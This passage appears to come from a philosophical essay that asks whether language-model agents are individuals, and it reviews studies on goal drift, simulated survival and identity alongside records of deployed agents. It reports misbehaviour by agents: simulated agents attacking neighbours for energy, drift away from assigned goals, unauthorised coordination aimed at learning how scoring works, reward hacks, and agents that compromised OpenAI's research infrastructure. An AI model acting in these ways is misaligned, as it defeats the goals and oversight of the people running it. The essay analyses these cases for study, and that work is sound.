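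Rodionov moved one change of this kind from the model to the scaffold. His general-purpose agent scored lower on the ARC-AGI-3 games than an agent organised specially for them, although the special agent had no extra information about the rules. He then told Codex not to restart games and had the controlling script restart them whenever a game was over, a convention already included in the environment's description. This closed about 34 to 60% of the gap. The higher score is not a sign of greater asymmetry. If the system is the session alone, it scored higher with less control over the terms of its interaction, and if the system includes the script, the control only moved from one part of it to another.

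Developers sometimes credit an agent with initiative that their own scaffold supplied. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session in which an agent selected and carried out tasks without instructions, within limits set by a policy. The developers' timer started the session with a message that the user had been away for more than 30 minutes, and the tasks came from *GenericAgent*'s built-in routines for patrol and self-improvement.

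*OpenLife* (2026), a field trial of six agents that posted on Discord, points the same way. The software's default prompt told each agent that it had "no independent goals", and by default the agents stayed silent when idle. After the researchers changed this framing, the share of messages that weren't triggered by a recent message rose steeply. The researchers also made other changes during the run, and they acknowledge that they can't separate emergence from the effect of the new framing.

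### What stays the same when parts change

Tests of identity in language-model agents measure something easier to achieve than individuality in the 2009 sense. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) checks agents against an "identity contract", a versioned document of facts about the agent, including the identifier of its "direct parent". Agents gave this identifier in all 48 responses to direct questions, but in only 1 of 48 responses to requests for a self-portrait that did not mention it. In a small follow-up, naming the fields that an answer should cover raised the number of complete answers from 0 of 8 to 7 of 8. The scoring was also inconsistent, as two language models that graded identical answers differed by 12.5 percentage points on average.

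A fact that appears only when the question points to it behaves like an entry in a file the agent can look up. Better recall would not change the conclusion about individuality, because someone else wrote the contract. A more informative test would replace parts of the agent and check what persists. *Identity Is More Than Recall* lists tests before and after a move to new software as future work.

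Szeider's runs suggest another candidate for what stays the same. All three Opus runs turned to philosophy even though they shared no memory. That regularity belongs to the weights, which thousands of other sessions also use, so it can't distinguish one session as an individual. Szeider also set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, between 0 and 0.2, so three runs from the same prompt would resemble one another anyway.

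After the tenth cycle, he had each of the six models continue each of the 18 histories, including those written by other models, and rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (fully human). o3 gave an average of 1.0 when continuing its own histories, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 gave 6.7 when continuing the same ones. Across all the histories, GPT-5's ratings averaged 1.6 and Sonnet's 6.9. Across all six raters, the histories that o3 had written averaged about 2.5 and those that Sonnet had written 7.1. The ratings are poor evidence about experience, but they suggest that a session's description of itself depends about as much on which model is running as on what the session has done so far.

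### Goals under pressure

Replacing the model mid-run can also affect which goal a session pursues. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) simulated an agent managing a stock portfolio. The system prompt, the standing instruction at the top of the context, gives the agent one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise emissions, and the available stocks never serve both. News items and messages from stakeholders then push the agent towards the other goal. Several models drifted towards it, mainly by continuing patterns already in the context.

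Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift at each step as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5 × (B_goal − B_rival) / B_total

B_goal is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, B_rival is the money in stocks that serve the rival goal, and B_total is the whole budget. An agent with 80% of its budget in the right stocks and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.2. Over 30 steps of pressure, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while versions of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 showed almost no drift.

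This steadiness often failed when a model took over from one that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues took a transcript in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted for 30 steps and had each newer model continue it for ten more. Qwen3 and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason at length before acting usually identified the assigned goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. All of these runs continued the same transcript, so some of the effect may be peculiar to it.

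Inherited drift partly resembles the self-sustaining patterns that could arise in the coding agent's session. Each drifting purchase adds to the transcript, which makes the next such purchase more likely, even after a different model takes over. But the environment also helps sustain the pattern, because the simulated stakeholders praise an agent that has drifted, and the pattern disappears when GPT-5.1 runs the agent, so it is at most a very weak individual.

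In another test, the same model and others pursued profit for 15 steps before the experimenters rewrote the system prompt to require low emissions. Qwen3 and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Sonnet and the GPT and Gemini models switched. Qwen3 seems likelier to have persisted because a long record of its own purchases outweighed an edit missing from that record than because it had made the goal its own. Keeping or dropping the goal did not make the agent better or worse off in either case.

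Menon and colleagues also built a simulated emergency department, where the system prompt told agents to rank insured patients ahead of uninsured ones. Patient deaths and messages urging the agents to put the most severe cases first pushed against this instruction. Most of the models followed it, and the scoring would have counted treating the sickest first as drift. That is sensible in a test of obedience, but the experimenters set the standard. Both environments also have only two goals and make the correct action fairly clear, which is seldom true of real work.

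### Survival in a simulated world

In the trading simulation, nothing happens to an agent that fails. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation that removes any agent whose energy runs out. The agents live on a 30 by 30 grid. Each uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and gains 50 from a piece of food. Agents may also reproduce, share energy, or attack a neighbour and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no instruction to survive.

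The most extreme test placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food, so an attack could only delay death. GPT-4o attacked in 83.3% of trials and both Gemini 2.5 models in 50%, while the two GPT-4.1 models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku never did. Haiku gave energy away in 83.3% of trials. Masumori and Ikegami call this the first empirical evidence of genuine survival instincts in language-model agents and say that larger models are more aggressive, although GPT-4.1, which they count among the larger ones, never attacked.

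The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, so there were probably six trials per model and condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when the experimenters added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game". By Fisher's exact test, a difference at least this large would occur about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect, and this was the largest difference among several comparisons.

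In another test the agents had to fetch treasure from the north within 20 steps. On a safe route nearly every model complied. When the route crossed poison, and the prompt warned that stepping on it would soon be fatal, compliance fell from 100% to 33.3% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro went ahead every time, but they got only about half as far as on the safe route, presumably because the poison killed them. The agents that turned back may have been protecting themselves, or they may have worked out that dying would stop them from collecting the treasure, an explanation that requires no norm beyond the assigned task.

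### Survival talk from the training text

People often write about hunger, danger, ambition and death. A model that continues their text well will produce plausible talk of survival when the context calls for it, and in a scaffolded agent the text the model generates determines the agent's actions. Masumori and Ikegami explain their results this way, suggesting that training on human writing embeds survival-oriented habits of reasoning. Szeider likewise attributes his agents' reflections on their own nature to training data.

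The same behaviour fits two explanations. The agent may be regulating its interaction according to something it needs, or it may be producing what a character in its position would do. The first explanation requires the behaviour to follow the agent's actual condition, while the second requires only that it follow the words in the context.

Masumori and Ikegami's prompt heavily emphasises survival. They told the agent that it would "die" at zero energy and that it could "kill" others, listed its descendants and its age in "steps survived", and asked at every turn for its thoughts and feelings. They found similar behaviour when they replaced "attack and kill" with milder phrases, but they kept the references to dying.

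Their sentence about a game is a better check because it leaves the energy, the food and the removal of dead agents unchanged. If GPT-4o had a need of its own, that need would be just as pressing with the sentence as without it. The drop in attacks therefore favours the explanation from text, if it holds up with more trials. Masumori and Ikegami instead take the drop to suggest genuine survival instincts in the original condition. That reading would make sense for a person, who stops fighting on learning that a danger is only a game because the danger is unreal, but the agent's simulated death was equally real in both conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials with or without the sentence, so the evidence is mixed.

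Szeider's runs are loosely comparable, because both studies used Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. His prompt did not mention death, and none of his agents tried to persist beyond its session or complained about existing in separate cycles. Their acquiescence is weak evidence, because they had almost no way to change their situation.

These agents also differ in mechanism from the simulated bacterium, whose own reaction governed its swimming. An agent on Masumori and Ikegami's grid receives its energy level as a number in the prompt, and the model computes just as well when the agent has 1 unit as when it has 343. Until the program removes the agent, low energy affects its choices only through that number.

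### A system built to deteriorate

One way around the problem is to build a system that faces consequences but has learned nothing from human writing about survival. Chen and Chen (2026) came close to this in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*. They turned Birhane and McGann's three requirements for linguistic agency (embodiment, participation and precariousness) into criteria that an engineer can check. A system is embodied if it has a continuing state that limits what it can do and is affected by what it does. It participates if its expressions and its partner's responses change what each does later. It is precarious if its ability to continue can deteriorate, partly because of its own actions, and if that deterioration changes how it behaves.

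They applied the criteria to familiar kinds of system. Persistent personal agents, which are language models that keep notes about their user from one session to the next, meet the participation criterion but not the embodiment or precariousness criteria. One such product, Hermes Agent, keeps notes that change its later replies, but the notes do not limit what it can perceive or do, and its actions do not damage them. This agrees with the analysis of the coding agent's notes file.

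By the same criteria, Masumori and Ikegami's agents meet all three requirements, because they have virtual bodies, exchange messages and die at zero energy. A language model that fails two of the requirements on its own therefore meets all three when an experimenter puts it on a grid with an energy counter. Chen and Chen can accept this, since theirs is a working definition for engineers. They say that self-production, organisational closure and norms generated by the system's own organisation would be a stronger achievement and a different target. Meeting their criteria is no reason to think that an agent meets the 2009 conditions.

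Chen and Chen then built what they call an Embodied Mortal Agent. It is not a scaffolded agent. A statistical controller chooses among four actions, and a fixed program supplies the words. In each encounter a partner makes a request, and the agent can refuse in silence, refuse and appeal for protection, answer and appeal, or answer and propose an exchange. Its health starts at 350 and can only fall. With *h* for health, each damaging event reduces it by

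b × (2 − h/350) × (1 + noise)

where b is the event's basic damage. Damage therefore grows as the agent weakens. Every encounter brings four ageing events with b = 1, which cost about 4 units at full health and 6 at half health. A partner who agrees to protect the agent cancels the ageing for that encounter. Answering a request costs the agent 1.75 units at full health, so compared with silence it pays only if the chance of protection is better than about 0.44.

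Over 60 encounters the agents learned which responses earned them protection. In one population the partners mostly rewarded an appeal after a polite request and an exchange after a businesslike one. In another the partners' preferences were reversed, and the agents learned the opposite responses. Health had a small effect on their choices too. When the experimenters left the agent's current health out of the calculation, the difference between its choices in good and very poor health shrank by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (identical choices) to 1 (no overlap). Agents that used what they had learned about styles and partners lived 5 to 6% longer than agents that ignored those distinctions.

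The most useful part of the design compares three regimes. In the first, damage accumulates until the agent dies. In the second, the agent suffers the same damage within each encounter, but the program restores its health before the next. In the third, its health never changes. A well-chosen answer won more protection in all three. In the first two, it also raised the agent's expected remaining life at the end of the encounter by about 0.3 rounds. This improvement carried over to the next encounter only when damage accumulated.

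That last result follows from the set-up, because a program that restores health to a fixed value leaves no difference to carry over. The agent's choices also depend on health partly by design, since the controller ranks actions by how long the agent can expect to live. In the two control regimes, it uses a different score that ignores health. Chen and Chen show, as they intended, that a working system can meet some of their three criteria without meeting the others, but they wrote the aim of living longer into the controller themselves.

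The Embodied Mortal Agent is therefore less like the leaking cell than it first appears. Its health depends on partners and costs and never rises, so nothing the agent does rebuilds anything. It has no network of processes that keeps itself going, so it does not meet the closure clause. It resembles the engineer's tank, except that the engineer has set the controller to switch off when the level reaches zero. Egbert and Barandiaran's habits come closer to the 2009 account, because performing a habit renews it.

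### A control that would separate the two explanations

Chen and Chen's reset regime suggests how to test a language-model agent. An experimenter needs to vary separately how the prompt describes a resource and how the resource affects the agent. Suppose an agent works over many steps with a store of notes, and a quantity X falls as it acts but recovers if it performs upkeep. In half the runs, low X makes the scaffold delete parts of the notes, so the agent's plans fail. In the other half, X has no effect. The prompt describes X either as life energy, whose loss means death, or as a counter with no stated meaning.

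| | Prompt says that low X means death | Prompt gives X no meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low X really damages the agent's notes | Both explanations predict upkeep | Only a norm of the agent's own predicts upkeep, once the agent has met the damage |
| Low X has no effect | Reproduced talk predicts continued upkeep, while a norm of the agent's own predicts that upkeep fades | Neither predicts upkeep |

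The informative cells are the upper right and the lower left. The agent needs time to discover what X does, because otherwise it has only the words of the prompt to go on. Reliably distinguishing a 60% rate of upkeep from a 40% rate takes roughly 100 trials per cell, so six would be far too few.

An agent with a task has a reason to maintain its notes whatever its own needs are, and the agents on the poisoned route may have turned back for a similar reason. The experimenter should therefore include runs with no task, or runs in which maintaining the notes delays the task and damaged notes do not hinder it. A capable model might also recognise an unnamed counter as a disguised survival game and play along. It would be harder to recognise a need that nobody writes about, such as keeping the ratio between the sizes of two files within certain limits so that the notes stay readable.

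Masumori and Ikegami varied the framing but not the consequences, and Chen and Chen varied the consequences in a system that doesn't use a language model to choose its actions. Upkeep in the upper right cell would be the best behavioural evidence so far that a language-model agent regulates itself according to its own condition. But the experimenter would still have made the notes depend on X, just as the programmers made the nodes fade in the habit models.

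## Observation: what records of deployed agents add

Most laboratory runs last a few dozen steps, in surroundings that an experimenter built. Companies now run agents all day on work they care about, and some publish figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, coding agents in the company's research organisation ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, points out that this figure adds up the running time of many agents at once. It doesn't mean that they did the work of three extra people, or that any one of them kept going for long.

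### How long agents keep going

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for many of the leading models. The horizon measures how difficult a task is by the time a human expert needs for it. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding about one of these models, Claude Mythos Preview, by saying that it "could work for 'at least' 16 hours". That wording suggests 16 hours of continuous work, a reading that METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explicitly rejects.

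To get the figure, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If two people need 4 and 9 hours, the task counts as a 6-hour task. METR then runs the agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits a curve that predicts success from human time:

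P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time, b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of 16 hours and b set to 1 for illustration, the agent would succeed on 80% of attempts at 4-hour tasks and 25% of attempts at 48-hour tasks.

The formula doesn't include how long the agent ran. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a 16-hour task in an afternoon. Conversely, METR would count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, even if an agent worked through them all in a single session lasting weeks. METR also chooses a scaffold, limits tokens and time, and pools the results of separate runs, so the horizon describes a model and scaffold that any number of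 sessions could share, not a particular session.

Even as a measure of difficulty, "at least 16 hours" is only a lower bound, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May. Those tasks were also tidier than most work, with success criteria that a program could check. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) puts recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a human working week, a figure it takes from another news outlet.

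Records of real work show more about whether agents manage without help. OpenAI used an automated classifier to judge how its researchers' requests turned out. In the six months to July, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI's follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that agents completed 13% of such tasks on their own in March and 35% in October. Across tasks of all lengths, the rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's and Google's data to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real research. Both kinds of figure can be accurate, because METR's come from self-contained test tasks and the others come from messier requests.

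For the 2009 definition, though, duration matters less than either side of that dispute might suggest. Some mechanical clocks run for eight days on one winding, and many adult mayflies live for a day or less, but only the mayfly is an agent. The length of unprompted activity is a measure of autonomy in the engineering sense. Researchers' interventions have some bearing on interactional asymmetry, because they often change the terms on which the agent works. An agent that worked for weeks without intervention would have more opportunity to set those terms, but someone would still have to check whether it did.

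### Who sets the goals

Anthropic announced in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work that Claude led. None of the work counted as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated "Lead" for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*).

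OpenAI similarly reports that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". It also sorted its agents' output by phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the findings. Output in every phase grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of the total.

Both companies were describing themselves. The closest thing to an outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year before and that human researchers remained in control, with AI mostly serving as a research assistant. It also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon", as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed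 up its own development?* (2026) reports. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check. Some of the remaining figures are rough estimates. For example, in informal polls and interviews, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with it.

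Better data would make these figures a more reliable description of who does what in a company, but the normativity condition requires that failing to meet a norm affect the system. The norm itself may come from outside. Even if Claude chose every experiment, the company would still have supplied the overall aim of building better models. A human project leader who chooses badly may lose her reputation or her job, but if a project that Claude leads comes to nothing, the company drops the project and Claude is no worse off. The share of work that Claude leads could therefore rise from 1% to 100% without bringing Claude any closer to having a norm of its own.

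The same applies to tests of judgment. For METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Current models may be poor at recognising what is worth doing, but even a model that became good at it would be recognising what was useful to METR.

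### A goal that nobody assigned

Agents sometimes pursue aims that no one gave them. METR reported in August 2026 that many agents had coordinated without authorisation and seemed mainly motivated by understanding how they were scored.

The developers had not asked for this and did not want it, but that shows only that the aim was not theirs, not that the agents had a norm of their own. A person doesn't authorise a tremor either, and the tremor serves no norm of the person's own. Whether the agents had one depends on where their interest in scoring came from and what happens to them if they fail to understand the scoring.

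This interest in scoring most likely comes from training. In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model that tends to work out what the scoring rewards will often score better, so training can strengthen this tendency without anyone intending it. When METR measures time horizons, it searches for "reward hacks", in which an agent earns credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task. Human reviewers check the suspicious runs and rescore them if necessary. METR would have little need for this search if only one group of agents took an interest in scoring.

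An inherited norm can still belong to the system that inherits it. Suppose a pupil studies past papers to learn what the examiners like. She learned to care about marks from her school, but that concern is now her own, and a bad mark affects her. The marks in an evaluation of agents, however, normally go to the evaluators and leave the weights unchanged, so the agents were no worse off if they misunderstood the marks.

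In training, however, the score does change the weights, which gives the agents a better claim to a self-generated norm. The tendency to study the scoring raises the score, and the higher score strengthens the tendency, much as Egbert and Barandiaran's robots maintained a habit by performing it. The tendency is also precarious, since training might remove it if the scoring stopped rewarding it. But the training process doesn't depend on the tendency and would go on scoring and adjusting a model that lacked it. The network therefore isn't closed, and on the evidence available I'd call the norm inherited rather than self-generated.

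That evidence is limited. Incidents become public because something went wrong and somebody investigated, while thousands of uneventful sessions go unpublished, so nobody can tell from such reports how common these aims are. What agents do and write may also suggest a motive without revealing the organisation that produced it, as was true of survival talk in the laboratory.

### Who keeps the agent in existence

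An experimenter can tell the leaking cell from the engineer's tank only by blocking the supply and waiting. OpenAI did something comparable in 2026, for its own reasons. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the container service it used for training, which supplied the isolated software environments where agents ran, and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. In September, the Press Trust of India reported, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models' tool use as well as training.

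A training program regularly saves the weights and its progress, so developers can stop a run and later continue from the last save. They lose time, but the saved model stays intact, as the coding agent's halted session did. By contrast, restoring the food supply won't revive a bacterium that has starved for too long.

Some organisms can stop for a long time, however. When food runs out, the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis* can turn itself into a spore, which survives for years with almost no metabolism. So being able to stop and restart doesn't by itself rule out individuality. But the bacterium has to build the spore's protective layers itself while it still has the energy, and it dies if it fails, whereas the agent's developers arranged for its files to be saved.

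On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments after early evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. During the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2% as researchers found other uses for the hardware. The increase made up for about 85% of the loss, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%.

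This resembles a cell switching to another food when it loses one, but the research organisation made the switch. The Astra-class models lost more than half of their supply without being harmed, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that they did anything to get it back. The pauses therefore support the earlier analysis, in which the whole deployment, including its staff, had a better claim to individuality than the model or the session.

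Records of deployed agents provide less evidence about interactional asymmetry. An agent that loses its tools loses most of its means of changing the terms of its interaction, and regains them only when the developer allows it. But the condition concerns only what typically happens, and companies don't pause their agents every day.

The phrase "when AI builds itself" suggests another candidate, a line of models in which each helps to build the next. At present people are part of that line, since they choose the research and decide whether to continue. Even if they withdrew, each model would produce a successor rather than maintain itself. Bacteria also produce successors, but each bacterium has to keep itself going until it divides, and a stored model does not. Hardware does wear out, so the case would be stronger if the models had to obtain their own electricity and repair their own machines,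 and lost both if they failed.
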